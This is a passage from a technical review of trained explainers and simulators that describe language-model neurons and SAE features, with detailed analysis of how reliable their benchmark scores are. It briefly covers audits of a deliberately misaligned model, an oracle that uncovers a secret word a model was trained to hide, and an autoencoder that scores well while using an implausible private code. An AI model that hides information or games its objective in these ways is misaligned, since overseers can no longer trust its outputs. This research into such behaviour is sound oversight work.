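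People who used the tool to change the model's behaviour needed descriptions that also ruled out the wrong contexts, and Choi and colleagues call for a score based on precision. Their own explainer could not learn this precision well in training, because the simulation scores were based mostly on top excerpts and so favoured broad descriptions.

Llama's tokenizer can split a single character in some writing systems into pieces that mean nothing on their own. Since the brackets go around tokens, the explainer may see broken symbols exactly where the neuron is active.

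### Later use of the trained models

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the neuron descriptions to study how LLaMA handles ethical questions, and groups the neurons with Transluce's method. GPT-4o-mini shortens each description, an embedding model helps to sort the short versions into groups, and GPT-4o-mini then writes a label for each group. Each label is therefore based on machine-written summaries of machine-written descriptions, and the simulation score applies only to the original descriptions.

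Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, gave the 2024 explainer a new kind of input. They studied which neurons lead a model to a particular answer and grouped those that play a similar part. For each group, they calculated how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neurons' activations. Each token again gets one number, so they could mark the important tokens with brackets and use the released explainer and simulator without retraining.

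Arora and colleagues tested the explainer on eight groups of neurons that help Llama answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The best of 20 descriptions scored 0.774 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.779. Each scored higher on four of the groups. In a separate test, they described which answers each group makes more or less likely, a task the explainer wasn't trained for. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and simulator, and it averaged 0.812 against the human's 0.648. These scores can't be used to rank the two explainers, because the tasks and simulators differ. But the second test shows that a general model can outscore an expert on a new task without any fine-tuning. Using the same model to write and score the descriptions may have helped.

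Drawing 20 drafts instead of five still brought substantial gains, but some of the winning descriptions are hard to read. In a larger set of such questions, one description begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader", and another gives "hard drinks" as an example of a location. These drafts outscored their competitors, as one would expect if the simulator sometimes gives high scores to text that makes no sense to people. The setting was unusual because every prompt asked the same question about a different city, whereas the explainer had been trained on varied excerpts. Arora and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 turn the descriptions into short labels, so a reader of the final diagram would not notice the nonsense.

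The labels can also mislead. In another experiment, the researchers studied a prompt that leads Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off a group of 51 neurons labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced the rate of harmful answers from 28% to zero. They concluded that the group seems to handle instruction-following in general, which the label does not suggest.

Their work also identified a gap in ordinary activation examples, which bracket the tokens where a neuron fires but don't mark the earlier tokens that made it fire. They traced those earlier tokens for 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama. Only in the first three layers could the eight preceding tokens explain most of the activation. The relevant words may be much further back in the excerpt, where an explainer can read them but has no sign that they are important.

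No fine-tuned explainer and simulator existed for Qwen3-32B, so when Arora and colleagues moved to this larger model from another family, they had to use Claude Haiku 4.5 for all the descriptions. The obstacle is the simulator, which predicts one number per token. Transluce therefore requires it to split text into tokens exactly as the subject model does. This means a specialised explainer and simulator need new training for each family of subject models, while a prompted explainer needs at most a new prompt.

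Other groups have kept the fine-tuned simulator but gone back to prompting the explainer. Liu and colleagues, for example, score GPT-4o's descriptions with a fine-tuned Llama simulator. They compare their method with Choi and colleagues' only through examples, and at least one of these doesn't clearly favour their own. In that example, they describe a neuron with the token "Rolla" and two broader categories of place. The single description from Choi and colleagues' method seems more informative than these three. It lists eight American towns, including Corvallis, Auburn and Stillwater, and adds that a university or a state often appears just before the name.

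*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division of labour to models that process chains of amino acids instead of words. GPT-4.1-nano, without fine-tuning, reads the proteins that most activate a neuron, along with known facts about them, and writes several candidate descriptions. A fine-tuned simulator then picks the best one. To check the labels, the researchers amplified neurons whose descriptions mentioned a property, such as high molecular weight, while the model generated a protein. This raised the weight, while amplifying neurons without such labels had no consistent effect. Structure was harder to control, and of 100 proteins generated with "zinc finger" neurons amplified, one contained a fully correct zinc finger, a common structural pattern.

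None of these studies repeats the 2024 work's central comparison between a trained and an untrained explainer reading the same excerpts. Transluce's researchers have since moved away from excerpts. Li and colleagues reused the simulator recipe for SAE features but trained their explainers to read vectors. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), by several members of the 2024 team, shifts the goal from describing single neurons to predicting the subject model's behaviour. It trains an assistant that receives a short list of active concepts and a question about that behaviour, and rewards it for correct predictions.

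## Training an explainer to read the internal vector

Several groups have trained explainers to turn a feature's decoder direction directly into a description. The explainers differ in how they receive the direction and in whether they are trained only on existing descriptions or also on measured activations.

### Putting a vector where a word should be

Researchers usually insert the vector at a placeholder word in the explainer's prompt, and the later layers process it as they would any other word. In *SelfIE*, the prompt asks a model to repeat or summarise a message, with the placeholder in place of the message. The vector often comes from a much later layer than the one it goes into. The researchers expected this to work because each layer adds its output to a running total, which should lead the layers to encode meaning in similar ways. In one test, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat had to choose which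 of two states an object was in at the end of a text-game passage, given only the internal vector from the object's last mention. It recovered 60% to 80% of the information, about as well as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

Later systems put the vector in different places and at different strengths.

| System | Where the vector goes in | How |
|---|---|---|
| *SelfIE* | Layer 3 | Replaces the placeholder's vector |
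| Li and colleagues | Before the first layer | Replaces the placeholder's vector |
| Meng and colleagues | The layer that the SAE describes | Adds to the last four tokens of the prompt, at a fifth of their average length |
| He and colleagues | After the second layer | Adds to the placeholder's vector, at equal length |
| Karvonen and colleagues | After the second layer | Adds to the placeholder's vector, at equal length |
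| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Before the first layer | Replaces the placeholder's vector, after rescaling by a fixed factor |

### Why untrained models read vectors poorly

The vectors in *SelfIE* were whole internal states from real text. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) tried the same thing with decoder directions in *Self-explaining SAE features*. They asked a model for the meaning of the word "X" and inserted the direction at "X".

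The researchers found that the result depended heavily on how strongly they inserted the direction. In ordinary use, the feature's activation sets this strength, but a bare direction has no activation, so researchers have to choose the strength themselves. The model wrote contradictory guesses if the vector was too weak, and a description that would fit any word if it was too strong. Because the best strength also varied from feature to feature, the researchers generated 32 descriptions per feature at different strengths. They then shortlisted three using a formula that combined how closely the model's state at the end of the prompt resembled the feature with how certain the model's prediction of its first word was.

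Untrained models also tend to describe what a word means when the feature responds to the word itself. One feature fires on words beginning with "Char", but the model described it as a gift, presumably because of "charity". Asking the model to repeat "X" four times, instead of defining it, sometimes recovered the letters.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the untrained reader's descriptions of features in the small model Gemma 2B as matching Neuronpedia's a little over half the time. Kharlapenko and colleagues then checked 100 of the mismatches by hand. Under strict marking, the two sources were about even, with only the untrained reader right in 20 cases and only Neuronpedia right in 21. Under more forgiving marking, which accepted a word's meaning in place of the word, the figures were 33 and 9. Neuronpedia's descriptions were a weak baseline, because at the time GPT-3.5 generated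 them from only a few excerpts per feature.

Meng and colleagues report a much worse result. In their main test, an untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote a description that agreed with the reference for 1.6% of features. They told the model about an "internal intervention" and asked it to complete the sentence "The target concept is:", with the vector inserted at one fixed strength. That prompt is reasonable for a model that will be trained on it, but poor for an untrained one. Li and colleagues instead asked an untrained Llama for a word's meaning, tried five strengths and kept the best result, which scored 40 out of 100 for agreement with the references, though on a graded scale and with a different SAE. The 1.6% is therefore a fair baseline for measuring what training added in Meng and colleagues' set-up, but it understates what untrained models can do.

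### Learning from reference descriptions

Li and colleagues trained explainers on SAE features from 31 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 131,000 features per layer. The references came from Neuronpedia. Training minimises

loss = −average of log p(E | Πv, ℓ)

where E is the reference description, v is the decoder direction and ℓ is the layer number. Π is a table of learned weights that converts v into a form that the explainer can take in. An explainer needs it only if it is a different kind of model from the subject.

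If a reference is four tokens long and the explainer gives each token a probability of 0.5, the whole description has a probability of about 0.06 and the loss is 2.8. At 0.9 per token, the loss falls to 0.4. The loss measures only how probable the explainer makes the reference's exact wording, so it doesn't reward a correct description that is worded differently, and it doesn't use the feature's activations.

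The researchers held out 50 features per layer for testing. They also tested two kinds of vector that were absent from the explainers' training: whole internal states from web text, and the difference between the states for two factual prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. For these vectors, the "activation" at a token is how closely the model's state at that token aligns with the vector.

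One baseline, "nearest neighbour", finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new feature's and copies its description. The other is the untrained Llama, using the best of its five attempts. The table gives agreement with the references, as graded by GPT-4.1-mini, and simulation scores from a simulator built with the Transluce recipe. All figures are multiplied by 100, so 45.1 is a correlation of 0.451.

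| Explainer | Agreement, SAE features | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole states | Simulation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
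| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of 5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Reference descriptions | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Training almost doubles agreement with the references, from 40.1 to 76.2, but raises the simulation score by only about a quarter, from 36.4 to 45.1. Much of what the explainer learned must therefore be what a Neuronpedia description looks like. The nearest-neighbour baseline supports this. It easily beats the untrained model on agreement, because it copies real Neuronpedia descriptions, but loses to it on simulation. The untrained model had the advantage of five attempts, so the true gain from training is probably somewhat larger than the difference in simulation scores.

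The trained Llama also scored slightly higher than the references it learned from, with a correlation of 0.451 compared with 0.433. These correlations account for 20% and 19% of the variation in activations. A model can outscore the references it was trained on if their errors are partly random, because an explainer that has learned from thousands of features will tend to give a mislabelled feature the kind of description that similar features have.

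Li and colleagues looked for such mistakes by checking 100 descriptions that had scored zero for agreement. They blamed the reference in about 44 cases, the judge in 11 and the rarity of the feature in 18, which left about 27 plain errors by the explainer. In one case where the reference was wrong, the feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly wrote that the feature marks comparisons or contrasts, but the reference description was about technical terms in computation.

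Some of the lead may come from phrasing rather than accuracy. The researchers trained both the explainer and the simulator on Neuronpedia descriptions, so the simulator may do best with typical Neuronpedia phrasing, and the explainer may use that phrasing more consistently than the original descriptions do.

### What "privileged access" means here

Li and colleagues use these results to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than another model trained for the same job. The explainer is a separate copy of the subject model, which training then changes. Like Qwen, it receives a vector from outside and does not observe its own processing, so the experiment involves no introspection, although the term "privileged access" suggests it. The researchers acknowledge that they use "self-explaining"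 loosely.

The copy represents information in much the same way as the subject model. A direction that means "legal text" in the subject model means much the same in the copy, whereas Qwen has to learn how the subject model's directions correspond to its own. Results from the 70-billion-parameter Llama show how much this matters. When its projection Π started from random numbers, it did worse than the 8-billion-parameter models on every measure. The researchers then trained the projection beforehand, on ordinary text, to turn the small model's internal states into the large model's states for the same words. The large model's simulation score on SAE features rose from 39.5 to 45.2, level with the self-trained explainer. On whole states, its score rose from 12.6 to 33.8, still well short of the self-trained explainer's 49.7.

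Llama-3-8B is also a different model from Llama-3.1-8B, but it did just as well as the subject's own copy. Its internal states are 97% similar to the subject's, compared with 0.1% for Qwen. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on features of Gemma-2-9B, the best explainer was the instruction-tuned version of that model, which scored 57.1 for agreement, against 43.5 for the subject's own copy and 34.5 for Llama. So the strict hypothesis that a model explains itself best fails in at least one case. The results fit better with the hypothesis that models with similar internal states explain each other well. This version is also more useful in practice, because researchers can increase the similarity with a projection. The comparison includes no pre-trained projection for Qwen, so it is unknown how much of Qwen's deficit one would remove.

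An explainer needs much less training data when its internal representations already match those of the model it describes. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, the self-trained Llama had reached 71% of its final agreement score and 80% of its final simulation score, while Qwen had reached 35% and 24%. Llama's simulation score at that point was about 36, the same as the untrained model's score with five attempts. Training on about 32,000 reference descriptions had therefore improved agreement and reduced the attempts needed from five to one, but it had not raised the simulation score above what the untrained model could reach.

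The researchers also report privileged access in other tasks, but the evidence there is less direct. In one task, they replaced part of Qwen's internal state with the state from another prompt and trained explainers to predict how Qwen's answer would change. The explainer built from a copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time, and the one built from Llama 54.1%. But a Qwen copy trained without the inserted vector still scored 59.9%, so more than half of the lead over Llama does not come from reading the vector, and may come from the copy being good at guessing what Qwen would say.

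All these features come from the running total that passes between layers. In early experiments, Li and colleagues also tried directions from other parts of the subject model, but the explainers described them poorly. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether this approach would work for neurons.

### Less data, other dictionaries and other models

Meng and colleagues checked the reference descriptions more closely before training on them, using 200 random features from one SAE for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For 155 of these features, the top excerpts had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the full sample. Other SAEs may have better descriptions, but unfiltered training references are likely to include many bad ones.

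They therefore had a language model filter the data, keeping a feature only if the marked tokens played a consistent role and the description was specific and fitted at least seven of the top eight excerpts. The test features passed the same kind of filter, so the scores apply to features with a clear pattern and a good label, which may be a minority of all features.

The researchers added each direction to the explainer's state h in a "norm-matched" way:

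h′ = h + α × n × v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction. The number n is the average length of the explainer's states at the four positions where the vector is inserted, and α is the chosen strength. If n is 50 and α is 0.2, every feature adds a vector of length 10, however long its decoder direction was. Training adjusts only the layers above the insertion point. The layers up to that point stay frozen because changing them would change what the direction means.

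Training largely solved the problem that untrained readers had with strength. Explainers trained at any α from 0.1 to 1 scored between 50 and 54 on the main test, and only a very weak α of 0.01 scored poorly, at 18.9. Each explainer was tested at the same strength it was trained on, so a single explainer might not work across the whole range.

The next table shows how agreement with the references grew with more training data. The "strict" features passed a tougher filter. The "early" features also passed that filter and come from the start of the SAE's feature list, which the SAE's training prioritises.

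| Training pairs | Main test | Early features | Strict features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% | 41.3% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 49.2% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |

The first 1,500 pairs account for more than two-thirds of the improvement on the main test. This fits the learning curve of Li and colleagues, and suggests that the model learns to use a vector at all after a little training, then improves slowly. These results come from the best configuration, in which the vector entered the 27-billion-parameter model at layer 16. When the vector entered at layer 53, the same model reached only 26.7% with 24,000 pairs. This may be because fewer layers remain after that point to turn the vector into words, but each layer also had its own SAE, and the features at layer 53 may have been harder to explain.

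Without further training, the best explainer also worked on a smaller SAE for the same layer, where it reached 64.4%. A laboratory could therefore train an explainer once and reuse it when it trains a new SAE on the same layer. The test features were different, so the score doesn't show that the explainer did better on the new SAE than on its original one.

To describe features from another model, the researchers trained an adapter that turns that model's states into the explainer's, much like the pre-trained projection of Li and colleagues. The adapter computes A(h) = Wh + b. Adding a feature v to a state changes the output by A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv, so the feature translates to Wv. For features of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the large explainer with an adapter matched the reference description 18.2% of the time, and an explainer built from the small model itself did so 17.6% of the time.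 For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 32.8% and 37.6%. The adapter thus transfers most of the explainer's skill without any new reference descriptions, though matching about one feature in five is not yet accurate enough to be very useful. All three models belong to the Gemma 3 family and split text into the same tokens.

Measuring agreement with the reference descriptions also doesn't show when the explainer improves on them. One feature fires mainly on "mere" before a noun phrase. Neuronpedia describes it as "just a basic descriptor", and the trained explainer as "mere followed by a qualifier". The second description is better, but the judge can only mark it as agreeing with the first. The judge is also lenient. It answers yes if either description covers the other or if the two have a strong direct association, so it would count "music" as agreeing with "jazz pianists". An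 explainer could therefore score highly with descriptions that are too broad. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness, and they report no simulation or generation scores that would.

### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

He and colleagues first use supervised training to teach their explainer to imitate Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. The explainer then learns from the subject model's measured activations.

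For each of several thousand new features, the explainer writes six candidate descriptions. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the researchers run the subject model on them. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer, and the best of those scoring at least 15% lower becomes the rejected answer. If the six scores are 20, 18, 16, 5, 0 and 0, the candidate scoring 20 is preferred and the one scoring 16 is rejected, because 18 is only 10% lower than 20. Rejecting a fairly good description instead of a complete failure makes the explainer learn finer distinctions.

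The explainer then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β × (w − l))

where w is how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred description above its starting value, and l is the same for the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the explainer may drift from where it started. The loss falls as the gap between w and l widens. After one round, the improved explainer writes new candidates and the process repeats.

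He and colleagues compared the trained explainer's descriptions with descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Neuronpedia. They tested 300 unseen features in each of two layers in three models. The generation score is the share of newly written sentences on which the feature's activation reaches half its recorded maximum, as in *SAGE*. The input and output scores follow Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Each table cell lists the scores for the trained explainer, GPT-5 and Claude, in that order.

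| Subject model and layer | Generation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 46.1 / 38.9 / 40.0 | 77.3 / 77.0 / 71.3 | 71.0 / 63.3 / 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 54.5 / 49.3 / 49.4 | 84.3 / 86.3 / 86.3 | 72.3 / 64.0 / 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 58.4 / 54.5 / 55.7 | 68.0 / 63.3 / 61.3 | 76.0 / 70.0 / 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 52.3 / 46.7 / 49.7 | 77.7 / 77.3 / 75.0 | 77.0 / 75.7 / 73.3 |
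| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 53.6 / 35.3 / 44.4 | 82.7 / 72.7 / 73.3 | 67.7 / 62.0 / 62.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 26.6 / 18.6 / 18.8 | 51.0 / 46.7 / 42.0 | 38.3 / 40.0 / 39.3 |

The trained explainer leads in 16 of the 18 comparisons. It loses to both prompted models on the input score for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and on the output score for layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B. The first loss is a difference of six features out of 300, and in the second all three explainers are close to the 33% expected from guessing, so neither means much. Two of the wins over GPT-5 on the input score are by a single feature each. He and colleagues also had a model write texts that should leave the feature inactive. On those texts, Claude's descriptions led to lower activations than the trained explainer's in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and GPT-5's did in layer 25 of Llama, though the differences were tiny.

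The published significance tests cover only layer 15 of Llama. The trained explainer's lead over GPT-5 is significant for generation (p = 0.001), barely significant for input (p = 0.046) and just short of significance for output (p = 0.058). GPT-5's generation score is 52.5 in the significance test but 54.5 in the main results, and using the higher score would shrink the lead from 5.9 points to 3.9. The tests don't compare the explainer with Claude, which scored higher than GPT-5 on generation.

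### How closely the reward resembles the test

In training, a language model writes texts of 15 to 30 words from the explainer's description of a feature, and the explainer is rewarded if one of them strongly activates the feature. In the generation test, a language model writes sentences of the same length from a description, and the researchers count how many strongly activate the feature. He and colleagues worded the two prompts differently to keep the explainer from exploiting the training prompt. Training and the test still measure nearly the same thing, so a higher generation score mostly shows that the training worked as intended.

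Their own experiments support this reading. The first round of DPO raised the generation score by 26% and the input score, which also relies on newly written sentences, by 20 points. The output score, which isn't part of the reward, rose by 5 points. When the explainer wrote more candidates per feature, which strengthened the selection for activation, the generation score rose and the output score fell. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between maximum activation and broader meaning.

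The reward also has two weaknesses. It takes the highest activation of the four texts, so three of them can fail without penalty. Like other generation tests, it also lets narrow descriptions pass easily. For a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development or programming instructions, the trained explainer named the Dart programming language and listed specific files and classes. A text written from this description raised the feature's activation to 135.5, far above the recorded maximum of 80.6, while one written from Neuronpedia's description left it at zero. The trained description is clearly more informative, but it is close to a set of instructions for activating the feature as strongly as possible, and the resulting text may be unlike the texts on which the feature normally fires.

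Performance on tests that are less similar to the training reward is stronger evidence. The trained explainer's output score, averaged over the six layers, is 67, compared with about 62 for each prompted model. In a test with people, three annotators read a description of a feature and chose which of two real texts activated it. The other text had a similar meaning but zero activation. Out of 50 features, the annotators were right about 43.7 on average with the trained explainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the reward involves neither real texts nor close counterexamples. The trained explainer's lead over Neuronpedia's default is large, but its lead over Claude is three features, which could be chance.

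The researchers also checked whether unrelated features received similar descriptions. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar vectors and measured what share also ranked among the 10% of pairs with the most similar descriptions. That share would be 10% if the wording were unrelated to the vectors. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for the trained explainer's. Training doesn't directly reward distinct descriptions, but specific ones are less likely to be similar.

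He and colleagues' comparison with prompting is limited because GPT-5 and Claude could not test their guesses about each feature, while the trained explainer had learned from thousands of tested ones. The comparison did not include an agent such as *SAGE*, which tests its guesses without any training. Another natural baseline would have been a prompted model that wrote six descriptions and kept the one with the highest activation.

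The tests also leave open how useful the explainer would be in practice. Training takes only roughly ten hours on one A100 GPU per layer for the smaller models, but for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B it used 15,000 of the SAE's 16,384 features, leaving fewer than 1,400 to describe. The explainer could also rewrite the descriptions of the features it had trained on, and might well improve them, but the tests cover only unseen features. Its value for a new SAE depends on the kind of transfer that Meng and colleagues found for their own explainer, which He and colleagues did not test.

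### Readers of whole internal states

Some trained readers, such as the Activation Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, are meant to answer questions about one or more internal states from any text rather than to describe single features. Activation Oracles train on a mix of three tasks: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the states came from. The third task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

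The main tests required the oracle to uncover something researchers had trained into a model. In one, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On three of four such tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best competing method of any kind.

The results for SAE features are less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding SAE feature descriptions to the training mix but left them out because the benefits were inconsistent. In the comparison by He and colleagues, Activation Oracles had lower generation scores than Neuronpedia's default descriptions in all six layers. This may be because the published training mix contains no decoder directions.

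*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises a problem with how researchers evaluate these systems. An internal state carries a lot of information about the nearby text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, without detecting anything that the text does not reveal. An explainer of single features cannot use this shortcut, because a decoder direction is not tied to any particular text.

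Fraser-Taliente and colleagues almost entirely removed the need for reference answers. In their natural language autoencoder, one model describes an internal vector in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to these descriptions found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents without them.

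The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, one might name a king the text never mentions. The objective does little to prevent this, because it rewards any description that the second model can decode, whether or not it is true. The first model also needs initial supervised training on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an autoencoder that started from implausible statements instead. It rebuilt the states almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. This is an example of the private code that researchers had feared in simulation scoring.

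A natural language autoencoder would not replace a feature explainer, even if its descriptions were accurate, because it describes the whole internal state at one token. Dozens of SAE features may be active there at once, and the description doesn't show which feature contributed which part.

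## Testing whether one explainer really beats another

Trained explainers have mostly beaten the alternatives by small margins. Transluce's explainer led a human expert by 0.06 in simulation score, and by 0.04 when the simulator was untrained. Using a different sample of test excerpts can change a score by far more than that, and a simple rule that ignores the description can pass some of the tests. Researchers can still find out which of two explainers is better if they use the same test for both and a good score on it depends on the description.

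### How well scores repeat

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much a feature's score shifts when one step of the procedure changes and the rest stay the same. Each experiment used between 159 and 267 SAE features from Pythia-160M, a small model, or Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one. The researchers varied the corpus, the random draw of ten excerpts from each feature's top hundred, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of the description. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

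They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance in scores between features, and W is the variance in one feature's scores across repeats. If one feature scores 0.8 every time and another scores 0.2 every time, W is zero and the ICC is 1. If one feature's scores vary as much across repeats as scores vary between features, the ICC is close to 0, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly below 0. By convention, an ICC under 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Each cell in the table gives the Pythia figure, then the Apertus figure.

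| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

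Simulation scores barely repeat from one draw to the next. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote the same description in three of the five draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, and the differences must come from the test excerpts. The description's detection score was 0.65 each time. Detection is the steadiest of the four tests, though its scores also repeat poorly when the draw changes. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten in another, so a list of an explainer's best-described features is unreliable if it comes from a single draw.

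The average scores also varied between draws far more than chance would explain. Over all the Pythia features, the mean simulation score in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With about 240 features and the spread of scores in the study, chance should move the mean by only about 0.02. The means for Apertus, which has entirely different features, followed almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Each draw must therefore have had something in common across all features. Perhaps the same random seed picked excerpts with the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. With the shared shifts removed, the published averages and spreads imply an ICC of roughly 0.1 for Pythia, which is still poor.

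This study's version of simulation probably gives less repeatable scores than the original. It prompts for one number per text, and a correlation over ten texts has a standard error of about 0.3. The original scores token by token, which gives hundreds of data points, although a few highly active tokens largely determine the result.

### What this means for comparing explainers

The researchers wanted to know whether these scores can show that one SAE is better than another. Two SAEs have different features, which can't be paired, so all the noise from the choice of excerpts ends up in the comparison. Two explainers, however, can describe the same features and be scored on the same excerpts. If a draw of excerpts lowers every score by 0.3, it lowers both explainers' scores, and the gap between them stays about the same. The near-zero ICC is therefore a good reason not to compare simulation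 scores from different papers, but it doesn't count against testing two explainers side by side.

The figures of 0.57 and 0.44 for a change of explainer measure whether the features that score well with one explainer also score well with the other. They don't measure which explainer is better. On Pythia, GPT-4o-mini's descriptions averaged 0.753 in simulation and Gemini Flash's averaged 0.740, a gap of 0.013 that is much smaller than the range of 0.65 between draws. Gemini Flash was slightly ahead on the other three tests, so which model looks better on Pythia depends on the test. On Apertus, GPT-4o-mini led on all four tests.

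Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation score, which is weak evidence that explainers don't win through phrasing. But Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, and when GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for Pythia fell from 0.86 to 0.80. A prompted scorer is also less likely to favour particular phrasing than a simulator fine-tuned on descriptions like the explainer's own. As a simple check on a fine-tuned simulator, researchers could have a third model reword both explainers' descriptions, then score them again with the same simulator. If the trained explainer's lead shrank, some of that lead came from wording.

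### Scores that need no description

Chen tested how well a rule can perform using only information about how the test items were built, without the description. The clearest case is fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit a description. Chen examined the results of 1,001 such tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small.

The code behind these tests marks the two kinds of excerpt differently. In correctly marked excerpts, it marks only tokens with activations of at least 30% of the excerpt's peak. In wrongly marked ones, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens are active at any strength in the correct excerpts. That count includes weakly active tokens, so the wrong excerpts have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. One can therefore answer by counting marks, choosing "wrong" when an excerpt has the fixed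 number and "correct" otherwise.

This rule scored a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. (Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on correct and on wrong excerpts, so guessing gives 0.5.) The rule has an advantage because Chen supplied the fixed number. A version that uses only the marks in the test still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the models. EleutherAI's current code has a different flaw. It always marks the same position in wrong excerpts, and a rule that checks that position scores 0.978.

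The test was badly built, but the models seem not to have used the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the test so that both kinds of excerpt had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score dropped to 0.499. The score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed by only 0.001, so the flaw had not inflated it.

Training could change that, because a model trained on flawed items can learn their flaws. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts are usually 17 tokens long, and 91% of the active ones peak on the middle token. Chen trained a small text model to predict activations from a description and one of these excerpts. On 100 new features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. An identical model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Always guessing the middle token would have scored 0.716. The score of the model trained with descriptions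 fell to 0.193 on text that Chen had cut at random points.

The fine-tuned simulators that score specialised explainers could have learned regularities of this kind. Even with well-cut excerpts, a simulator can learn that a rare noun is more often active than "the". This knowledge doesn't depend on the description, so it raises every explainer's score by about the same amount and is more likely to hide a difference between two explainers than to create one. It also makes percentages misleading. If a simulator scores 0.40 without any description, explainers at 0.50 and 0.55 differ by 10% in total score but by 50% in what their descriptions add. Training a second simulator without descriptions would measure this baseline score.

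### Telling excerpts apart and telling tokens apart

OpenAI's 2023 data have another weakness because they mix each neuron's top excerpts with random ones. Chen tested an oracle that predicts an excerpt's true average activation for every token in it. Although this oracle doesn't distinguish between tokens within an excerpt, it scored 0.288 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

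No real simulator has that information, so 0.288 is the highest possible score for predictions that give every token in an excerpt the same value. OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first, and a much cruder rule that predicted 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227, which also beat GPT-4. GPT-4 had not seen this order, so it could not have used the rule. The result shows how much of a pooled correlation depends on knowing which excerpts are the active ones.

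The score can be split exactly into a part from telling tokens apart and a part from telling excerpts apart:

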